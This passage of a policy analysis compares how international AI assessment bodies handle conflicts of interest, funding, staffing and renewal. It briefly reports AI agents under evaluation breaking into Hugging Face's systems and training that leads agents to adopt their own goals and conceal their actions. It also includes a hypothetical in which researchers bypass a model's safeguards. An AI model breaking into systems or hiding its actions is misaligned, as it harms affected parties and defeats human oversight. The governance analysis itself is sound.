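In July 2026 Tucker and colleagues objected that the Panel had published no declarations from individual members. It had named its donors, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but had not given amounts or conditions or separated money from help in kind. The founding resolution asks for voluntary contributions to be "made public in the interest of full transparency". A list of names arguably meets that request, but it does not show whether a donor paid for a few flights or half the staff.

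The founder of eBay set up the Omidyar fund with money from the company. Tucker and colleagues find it awkward that a panel worried about concentrated power in AI depends on three rich governments and a technology fortune, but they write that none of this is evidence of capture. Tech Policy Press, which published their article, disclosed beneath it that the publication has also received Omidyar grants. A few foundations pay for much of the independent work on AI, including some of the criticism of their other grantees.

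On 25 September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. This is not an admission of bias, because the resolution expects members to have conflicts and to declare them. The UN may have acknowledged conflicts that it already knew about and thought harmless, as WHO did with its influenza advisers. Without published declarations, outsiders can't tell whether it did. The members do not appear to have replied in public, and the Panel does not appear to have adopted a new conflict policy since.

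Four days before Ahmed's article, the Panel had published a brief, unflattering to OpenAI, on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at the company broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the findings. The immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been overlooked. The more serious lesson was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do.

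The finding against OpenAI counts in the Panel's favour, since members with ties to OpenAI's investors evidently did not stop it. It is weaker evidence that members who work for competitors are independent, because it does their employers little harm. The criticism of training methods is stronger evidence on that point, since Google and Meta train agents in broadly similar ways.

### How other bodies handle declarations

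Tucker and colleagues compare the Panel with three established bodies. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the EU, publishes each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable database. WHO discloses members' interests around meetings and reports. A standing committee at the IPCC reviews declarations in confidence.

| Body | Who can see a declaration | What can happen to an expert with a conflict |
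|---|---|---|
| EMA | Anyone | EU law bars experts from financial interests in the drug industry that could affect their impartiality |
| WHO | WHO's staff, who publish relevant interests | Staff can exclude the expert, limit the expert's part, or allow it and disclose the interest |
| IPCC | The reviewing committee | The expert must resolve the conflict or step aside, with rare exceptions that the IPCC must explain in public |
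| UN Panel | The UN, which receives them with nominations | The founding resolution does not specify |

These differences partly reflect what is at stake. An EMA committee can determine whether a single company can sell a product, so one member with shares in that company could matter a great deal. An IPCC chapter summarises thousands of studies, and a dozen or more authors have to agree on it. The UN Panel mostly does the IPCC's kind of work, but a brief on one company's incident is closer to the EMA's.

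Confidential review also has advantages. Volunteers may refuse to serve if the public can look up their investments, and a member from a country with few AI experts may be hard to replace. The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy until 2011, when it adopted one after an outside review pointed out the gap. Under that policy, a strong scientific opinion is not a conflict if the expert does not stand to gain personally from it. The IPCC handles such opinions by balancing the views on its author teams.

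The influenza case partly supports Tucker and colleagues' call for itemised declarations. When WHO finally released its advisers' interests, the review found nothing in them that justified the suspicion, and earlier publication might have prevented much of it. But publication alone would not help readers assess Barral's role, because the Panel's website already shows that she works at Google. Readers would need a record of recusals to know which passages she helped to write and whether she withdrew from any.

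### Evidence from the companies

The Panel acknowledges in its preliminary report that AI companies largely design the methods for testing their own systems, and that government experts mostly receive the data that developers choose to share. Without independent assessment like that in medicine or aviation, it writes, "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill".

Tucker and colleagues accuse the Panel of then relying on the same kind of evidence without explaining how it corrects for this. Only about 20 of the report's 386 references name an AI developer as author, and roughly half of those merely document particular models, though papers by company employees under their own names would add to the count. Three examples suggest that the companies' influence depends less on the total than on which claims rest on their work.

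The Panel's preliminary report includes a two-page box on the cyberattack abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos. It describes a 27-year-old flaw that the model found in the operating system OpenBSD, a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, and a jump in security fixes for the Firefox browser from 20 or 30 a month to 423. The Panel calls this a 1,000 per cent surge, though its own figures imply at least 1,300 per cent. The box's sources for Mythos's results are Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to the model, and a blog post by Mozilla, which makes Firefox and took part in the project. The flyingpenguin blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* groups these two sources with an Anthropic research page that the Panel cites elsewhere, and calls them "an entirely closed circle of three self-interested documents".

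That is harsh, because outsiders can check some of these claims. Other programmers can inspect a flaw in OpenBSD once someone has reported it, and Mozilla knows how many bugs it fixed. But the companies chose which successes to announce, and the box gives no figures for false alarms or human effort. An outside review was also available. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of trend. It found the practical gain in finding flaws, which the Panel's box mostly discusses, to be unclear.

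The second example is easier to miss because the Panel does not name the company. The Panel says health tools work best when designers fit them to local conditions, and cites an AI assistant in a national health app that sorted patients with 93 per cent accuracy, against 85 per cent for a "comparable foreign solution". The only source, reference 184, is a trade-magazine article about an assistant built on GigaChat, the AI model of Sberbank, where Neznamov is a managing director. Digital Watch reported that Ukraine was worried about a possible conflict of interest involving the Russian nominee, who appears to be Neznamov. Nothing shows that he suggested the example, which takes up one sentence in a long report, but readers have to look up the reference to discover the connection. A published recusal record would show whether he had a part in including the example.

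The Panel took its headline benchmark scores from Epoch AI and Scale AI. Neither builds leading chatbots, but OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, one of the three tests in the Panel's main chart, and had access to most of its problems, and Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI in 2025. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, supplied the report's estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Tucker and colleagues describe such sources as "developer-adjacent". That seems fair for FrontierMath and rather unfair for METR, although METR needs companies' cooperation for access to much of what it studies.

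### What an evaluator may publish

A company can withhold evidence from readers of an independent assessment, as Anthropic did with METR's. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR used the company's internal data to estimate how fast its models were improving. On well-specified tasks, the pace was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, and most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR could publish that conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

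Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. A detailed account of how a leading company makes faster progress would help its rivals, and people who worry about AI risk might prefer that nobody published it. But the same redactions would suit a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny, and readers can't tell the two motives apart. METR is in roughly the position of the joint pesticide meeting, whose experts also saw confidential studies that the public could not. METR's readers at least know that something is missing, whereas readers of a summary that governments have softened may not.

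METR also judged that a risk report Anthropic published in August understated the acceleration. The UN Panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research, and it has no power to demand data from anyone. In September, a panel working from public documents would have had the August report but not the figures behind it. Disclosing every member's shareholdings would not have given the panel those figures.

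The border-control case has the same weakness. Suppose the maker of the face-recognition system lets a panel test it but treats the error rates for each nationality as a trade secret. The panel could report a serious problem, and the government with the contract could reply that the panel had shown no proof.

### The case for keeping company experts

If companies hold so much of the evidence, excluding their employees could make a panel more independent but less informed. Private firms produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, according to figures the Panel quotes, so their staff have much of the practical knowledge of how to train and test such models. A strict ban would also be hard to define. Oweke writes that industry funds much AI research, so many professors would fall under it too. Savarese is both a professor at Stanford and Salesforce's chief scientist.

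The IPCC has worked with company scientists for years. Haroon Kheshgi of ExxonMobil was a lead author of the chapter on emissions in the IPCC's 2018 report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. That chapter found that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030, an unwelcome conclusion for an oil company. Kheshgi was one of about a dozen lead authors and could not have dictated the text. The chapter drew on published models of the energy system, so the other authors didn't need ExxonMobil's data to disagree with him.

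An AI panel can't count on that safeguard. If only a company employee knows how a model behaves in training, the other members have to take that person's word. Employment contracts usually forbid people to share unpublished results, so the employee may not be able to tell them. Oweke notes that employees have accused some of these firms of suppressing unfavourable research. A company member may therefore bring good general judgement about what is feasible but not the evidence the Panel lacks, and a former employee or an academic with industry experience could often offer the same judgement.

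One possible compromise is IARC's category of invited specialist, for people who have relevant knowledge and a conflict of interest. They attend the meeting and answer questions, but they don't write the evaluation or vote. The UN Panel could do something similar with outsiders, since its founding resolution lets it consult external experts informally. For the four members who already have seats until 2029, it would need a rule on recusal from particular passages. Barral could then explain to the other members how Google DeepMind tests its models, but leave the room while they decided what to write about Mythos, because Google is an investor in the company that built it.

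## How the new AI panels are built, and what the record implies for them

Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. He can settle a disputed sentence himself in the Safety Report, but on the UN Panel he needs the broad agreement of thirty-nine other members. Governments can't veto a sentence in either. Unlike these two, the EU's scientific panel on AI is hosted by a regulator that can fine the companies its experts study.

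### The Safety Report

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains the procedures for the first edition. The Chair decides the scope, picks the writers and has the final say on the content, "including wording in the final version". Each country that attended the Bletchley summit nominates someone to an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice and comments on drafts. If the nominees can't agree, the Chair decides. A nominee who still objects may record the disagreement in a footnote or an appendix. A government therefore can't get a sentence removed unless its nominee persuades the Chair.

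Those procedures applied only to the first report, whose final version came out in January 2025. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that the writing team, led by the Chair, jointly had "full discretion". The nominees of 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD gave "technical feedback only".

Many nominees are officials. The July 2025 membership list, on the page for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, includes France's national coordinator for AI, an adviser to Saudi Arabia's data authority and a deputy general counsel at the US Commerce Department. Japan chose Sony's chief technology officer. Nominees see drafts early and are expected to promote the findings at home, so governments get much of the involvement that Andresen and colleagues recommend, but they don't get a vote.

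The countries named in the 2026 edition do not include the United States, and Bengio and colleagues give no reason. If the United States has withdrawn, it has lost its early access to the draft and its right to a footnote. Its withdrawal would give the report's writers a little more freedom, but they would lose direct contact with the government that has the most influence over leading AI developers.

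The host's staff have more opportunities than the nominees to shape the text. The 2026 edition lists nine secretariat staff at the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government, and five at Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. Under the 2024 procedures, the secretariat advises on the choice of writers, collates the nominees' comments, coordinates the edits and advises the Chair on making the report suitable for policymakers. A civil servant giving that last kind of advice might suggest a milder verb for good reasons. The page for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) denies that governments or industry influenced the content. Outsiders could test that denial if the secretariat released the drafts and comments, as the IPCC does, but the 2024 procedures don't include this step.

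Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 draft, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. They had no more formal power than the thirty or so civil society groups that also reviewed it. But when a developer corrects a technical description of its own model, few others can check the correction, so the writers may find its comments harder to reject.

After "extensive consultation", Bengio also limited the second edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. He dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly to avoid duplicating the UN Panel. The remaining subjects are the ones where the writers depend most on developers for evidence.

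The two assessments overlap more than this division of labour suggests. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, is the UN's nominee to the Safety Report and coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat. India's nominee, Balaraman Ravindran, sits on the UN Panel, as do two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf. The OECD's nominee to the Safety Report in July 2025 was Audrey Plonk, who had explained the GPAI merger to the press. The UN Panel also cites the Safety Report twice. If both bodies reach the same conclusion, a government shouldn't count that as two independent confirmations.

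### The UN Panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI without a process for governments to approve its text. The co-chairs present the Panel's work to the Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views", and the annual report at the Global Dialogue. In its preliminary report, the Panel states that it had full discretion over the content and that the report doesn't represent the views of the UN. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel states that the Panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval".

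Consensus among forty experts can soften a report even when no government takes part. At the launch in July 2026, Maria Ressa told reporters that the findings were "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. She said such a group moves towards the centre because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. The members had written the report in about six weeks. Ressa may have been exaggerating the danger for the journalists, but the mechanism she described is plausible. It resembles what happens in a government plenary, although experts have to argue from evidence and a delegate can simply refuse. The Panel hasn't defined "broad consensus", so readers can't tell whether one member could keep a finding out.

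The Panel has to decide this and many other things for itself. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed operating principles and so adopted a vague resolution. The IPCC's plenary wrote its rules on conflicts of interest, report preparation and voting, but at the UN the Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have this job. Nine months after its first meeting, the Panel does not appear to have published any rules of procedure. It may have adopted some internally, since forty people would have struggled to hold more than sixty online meetings without them.

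Governments had not wanted the UN's digital technology office to run the secretariat, but according to the FAQ, Gill and his office coordinate it. The secretariat also includes staff from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture.

According to the staff list in the preliminary report, Gill and eight of his staff handled coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications. Nine rapporteurs (usually the people who write up a group's discussions) came from five other parts of the UN system, including three from UNESCO. Three editors from the United Nations University helped with drafting. They answer to the Panel for the content and to their university for everything else, an arrangement the Panel says is meant to protect its scientific independence.

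No similar protection is described for the rapporteurs, and they may need it more. The Panel plans a brief on how well existing AI governance instruments work. UNESCO has such an instrument, the recommendation on the ethics of AI that its member states adopted in 2021. If a UNESCO employee takes notes while experts discuss whether that recommendation has achieved anything, the employee has a reason to describe it generously, as an FAO official might with a report on livestock. The Panel could avoid this fairly easily by assigning a rapporteur from outside UNESCO to that brief.

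UN staff also helped to choose the experts. The Inquirer reported that the ITU, UNESCO and Gill's office reviewed the 2,600 candidates for the Secretary-General. The American delegate complained about "the nontransparent way" the Panel was chosen. The United States opposed the Panel anyway, but the complaint has some merit. The organisations that screened the candidates now supply the staff, so the same few offices influence both selection and staffing, two of the five levers.

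Governments confined the Panel to non-military AI in the resolution. The Panel has read this strictly and regards the misuse of chemical and biological technology as outside its mandate to the extent that the military is involved. It could therefore examine how AI might help a terrorist make a pathogen, but not how AI might help an army make one. Within those limits it chooses its own topics, although it says it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". China has already urged it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", according to Digital Watch.

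The weakest part of the Panel's design is how its continuation is decided. Members serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, as Minkara notes on the website of the UN's Washington office. But under the resolution, the Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference during a review of the UN's digital agreements at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI expects its next annual report to inform the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. Governments will therefore have that report fresh in mind when they decide the Panel's future, and the experts know this as they write it.

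### The EU's scientific panel

The EU is more than an intergovernmental body. Its member governments help make its laws, but its permanent executive, the European Commission, applies many of them directly to companies. One of these laws, the AI Act of 2024, requires the Commission to set up a scientific panel of independent experts. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models, and its AI Office does the day-to-day work.

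The European Commission appoints the EU's experts, up to 60 of them, after an open call, under rules it adopted in March 2025 (European Commission, 2025). Candidates may attach a statement from a national authority vouching for their expertise, which gives governments a small, visible part in the selection. According to the rules' recitals, experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. That standard would presumably exclude the UN Panel members employed by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce. The AI Act also requires the EU's experts to publish declarations of interest.

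Much of the panel's work is technical support. The European Commission's June 2025 call lists advice on which models to classify as posing systemic risk, help with tools and templates, and assistance to the national authorities that police AI products. The panel also has an unusual power under Article 90 of the Act. If the experts have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, they can send the AI Office a reasoned warning, called a "qualified alert". The Commission may then demand documents from the developer, test the model or take no action.

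The European Commission's staff have considerable control over how the experts work. Under the Commission's *Article 8 Rules of procedure* (2025), the experts adopt their rules by simple majority, but only on a proposal from the secretariat and with its agreement. They also need its agreement when they review the rules, at least every two years. If the experts wanted to publish every alert on the day they sent it, the secretariat could refuse to propose that rule.

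The panel has had little time to build a record. The Commission was still recruiting experts in mid-2025 and gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026. Article 90 also does not require anyone to publish an alert, so a lack of public alerts would not show that the experts had been timid.

### The designs side by side

The merged GPAI is the only one of the four bodies in which governments approve the experts' text.

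| Lever | Safety Report | UN Panel | EU scientific panel | Merged GPAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The Chair picks the writers. Governments nominate advisers. | The Secretary-General proposes 40 names and the General Assembly appoints them. | The Commission picks up to 60 experts after an open call. | Governments nominate experts, and the secretariat can invite others. |
| Agenda | The Chair sets the scope within the risks of general-purpose AI. | Members choose topics, except military ones. | The AI Act lists the tasks. Experts decide when to send an alert. | The plenary decides by consensus. |
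| Approval of text | The writers and Chair decide. Under the 2024 rules, nominees may add footnotes. | Members decide by "broad consensus". | Experts write the advice, and the Commission decides what to do with it. | The plenary decides by consensus. |
| Money and staff | The UK AI Security Institute and Mila supply the secretariat. | The UN's digital office leads a mixed staff. Three governments and a private fund donate. | The Commission supplies both. | The OECD's core budget pays most of the cost, and the secretariat drafts. |
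| Continuation | Britain hosts the report until countries agree on a new home. | The General Assembly may decide from September 2027. | EU law requires the panel to exist. | The partnership has no end date. |

The new bodies protect experts' freedom to state findings better than GPAI does, but only the EU panel's continued existence is comparably secure. Governments that wanted to punish the UN Panel or the Safety Report for an awkward finding could most easily do so by withholding staff, money or renewal.

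### One finding in four bodies

In a hypothetical case set in June 2027, a leading American developer has said that its newest model refuses to help plan cyberattacks. University researchers get around the model's safeguards in 60 of 100 attempts, using a trick that a student could learn in an afternoon. The developer replies that it has fixed the problem but won't release its own test results.

The Safety Report's publication schedule would cause the first delay. Each edition so far has appeared shortly before an AI summit, and the second was announced days before the summit in India (International AI Safety Report, 2026). If the next suitable edition were due in early 2028, policymakers would wait eight months for the finding, and the model might be obsolete by then. The developer would probably see the draft as an industry reviewer and ask the writers to mention the fix, which would be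 a fair request if anyone could verify the fix. Staff at the AI Security Institute would collate the comments, and the institute has a reason to stay on good terms with developers because it also tests their models. But Bengio could keep the sentence however many people objected.

The UN Panel could act sooner by publishing a thematic brief, as it did within months of the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Oweke points out that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, so an error is more likely. Some members would want the brief to say "safeguards failed in 60 of 100 attempts", others "researchers have reported ways around some safeguards", and the search for broad consensus would favour the second. A member who worked for the developer could take part in that argument, since the founding resolution doesn't specify when members must withdraw. The US government couldn't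 stop the brief, but it could complain, and could raise the complaint again a few months later when the Assembly considered the Panel's future.

The EU's panel could do the most with the finding, because its alert could lead the Commission to demand the unpublished test results, test the model itself and eventually fine the company. But the Commission could also accept the experts' wording in full and still decide that the case was a low priority. An American administration could press the Commission to drop the case, perhaps during trade talks. The experts would have stated their finding freely, but the public might never learn of it.

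At GPAI, the United States could block the report on its own, and ONE AI's confidentiality terms might keep the experts from explaining why it wasn't published. The experts could still publish under GPAI's affiliated brand if they raised their own funding.

The researchers would already have published their paper, so none of these bodies could suppress the finding altogether. A panel's endorsement would still matter, because a minister cannot easily judge one university's claim against a large company's denial.

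### What stronger protections would cost

Each of the new bodies could protect its experts better, and each protection has a price that its supporters tend to leave out.

Governments are less committed to a text that experts control. Expert control does protect findings that governments might remove. Delegates at the 2014 Berlin meeting, for example, removed those closest to their own negotiations. But governments that approve an IPCC summary line by line find it awkward to dispute its findings later, whereas a minister who dislikes the UN Panel's report can call it the opinion of forty people. The Panel also gives up recommendations, which Bengio said at the launch would make its work "very politicized", so it has nothing like the tuna scientists' catch limit to hold governments to.

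The government council that Morse and colleagues proposed in 2025 is a compromise between the two. Changing the text would take the votes of two thirds of its forty states, so a government that wanted to cut the finding about the American developer would need 26 allies. This would protect the experts much better than consensus. But the council would also have a say over the list of experts and the budget, and the histories of Robert Watson and the IEA suggest that governments can use these to press experts hard without changing the text. If governments ask for more say over the Panel in 2027, a council that could only add footnotes would reduce the experts' independence less than the full proposal would.

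Staggered terms would make it harder to replace a troublesome panel all at once. All forty UN terms end on the same day in February 2029, so one vote could change every member. If governments had not agreed on a new list by then, the Panel would have no members, even with its mandate intact. If a third of the seats came up for renewal each year, at most 14 members would change at a time, so hostile governments would have to win two votes in a row to replace a majority of 21. But annual votes would also give them three times as many chances to object. The United States called for a recorded vote on the first list and would probably do so every year, which might deter some good candidates.

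Funding is harder to arrange. The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources", supplemented by voluntary contributions, which have so far come from three governments and the Omidyar fund. If the four gave equal amounts, losing one would reduce the Panel's donations by a quarter, compared with a twentieth in a pool of twenty equal donors. But the pool that Tucker and colleagues propose may raise less money, since ministries like to show what they paid for. Multi-year pledges are even harder for governments that set budgets annually. GPAI's members chose the simpler option of funding from the OECD's core budget, but in exchange the experts' reports need the plenary's approval.

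A separate secretariat would mostly protect staff in the position of the former FAO officials, since the experts have other jobs. The UN Panel could extend its arrangement for the three editors to the nine rapporteurs, so that none of them answered to an agency for the content of their work. The protection would be incomplete because the United Nations University would still decide on their contracts. People outside the UN's policy offices would also know less about what governments needed, and the Global Biodiversity Assessment was ignored by its intended readers for that reason.

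Publishing interests and dissents would be the easiest of these measures, and the UN Panel could do both without outside approval. WHO's experience with its influenza advisers suggests that keeping interests secret can do more damage than the interests themselves. Some volunteers would object to having their investments published, and a few might leave. Dissents could also be misused. The Safety Report's 2024 procedures give the right to a footnote to the governments' nominees and not to the writers, so an official could present a government's objection as a scientific disagreement. The UN Panel could avoid this by giving the right only to its forty members and requiring them to cite evidence.

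Access to evidence is the one protection an expert network can't give itself, as Cochrane's reviewers found with Roche's Tamiflu trials. Article 91 of the AI Act partly addresses this by letting the EU's experts ask the Commission to request information from a developer when they need it for their work. The Commission decides whether to send the request, and the experts must keep what they learn confidential. Readers would therefore have to trust people who had seen documents they had not, as the public did with the joint meeting on pesticides. That is still better than a panel in which nobody has seen the documents.

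### A home for the Safety Report

Britain has promised to run the Safety Report's secretariat only until countries agree on "a suitable long-term international home". A UK government press release in January 2025 said the choice would depend on discussions at the UN, in the network of AI safety institutes and in other forums. Countries do not appear to have agreed on a home since. GPAI's members used their search for a permanent arrangement to rewrite all of GPAI's other rules, and the Safety Report's supporters could easily do the same.

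Britain commissioned Bengio and renewed him as chair for 2025, and he went on to lead the 2026 edition. The 2024 procedures give the Chair the final say on everything in the report but contain no rule for choosing the Chair. Whoever becomes host could therefore change the report by appointing a more accommodating chair, without changing the procedures.

Writing for the Carnegie Endowment, Pouget and colleagues (2024) argued against a single UN host for both assessments. Their case is stronger now that the UN Panel exists. The two bodies already share people and sources, and a single secretariat, with one budget that could be cut, would remove much of the remaining difference between them. Merging them would save money and spare busy experts some duplicate work, which were also good arguments for the GPAI merger.

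Moving to the OECD would give the Safety Report stable money and experienced staff, and the report's forecasts for 2030 already draw on OECD research. But under GPAI's current rules, any of the 47 members could block the report, so the move would make sense only with a written exemption from plenary approval. The network of AI safety institutes has the technical staff to judge the evidence, but its members are government bodies that depend on access to developers' models.

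The AI summits are another candidate. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) argues for a durable summit secretariat, partly because the series still relies on an "ad hoc" one even though it has hosts lined up to 2028. Bengio is a co-author. A permanent secretariat could presumably look after the Safety Report too. But each summit's host sets its agenda, so the report's staff would need protection from a new host government every year or so.

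Keeping the secretariat in Britain, with Mila as a partner, may be the safest choice for the experts' findings for now. The Chair and writers control the text, and the host has published two editions without any sign that it changed them. But one government could end the arrangement on its own, and developing countries have no more reason to trust a British secretariat than they had to trust the small group of scientists who advised on climate before the IPCC. A contract of five years or more, shared costs and a published rule for choosing the Chair would reduce the first problem but do little to build developing countries' trust.

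Two political initiatives from November 2026 could change all of this. On 23 November António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

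Disclosure could make the UN Panel and the Safety Report less dependent on what companies choose to announce, if developers had to report serious incidents to governments and governments passed the reports on. Giving the UN Panel oversight duties would be riskier. A body that checks whether countries or companies have kept their promises has to name those that have not, which makes it more like the Security Council's panel on North Korea than the IPCC. The UN Panel has the members and standing to attract such a task, but the governments it named would then have a strong reason to weaken it. Bengio's argument for avoiding recommendations also applies even more strongly to enforcement. A separate inspectorate could do the checking, and the Panel could use its results.

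Guterres's deadline also falls in November 2027, early in the session at which the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel. Diplomats would then be negotiating a framework for AI and the Panel's future in the same months, and a government could offer to support one in exchange for changes to the other.
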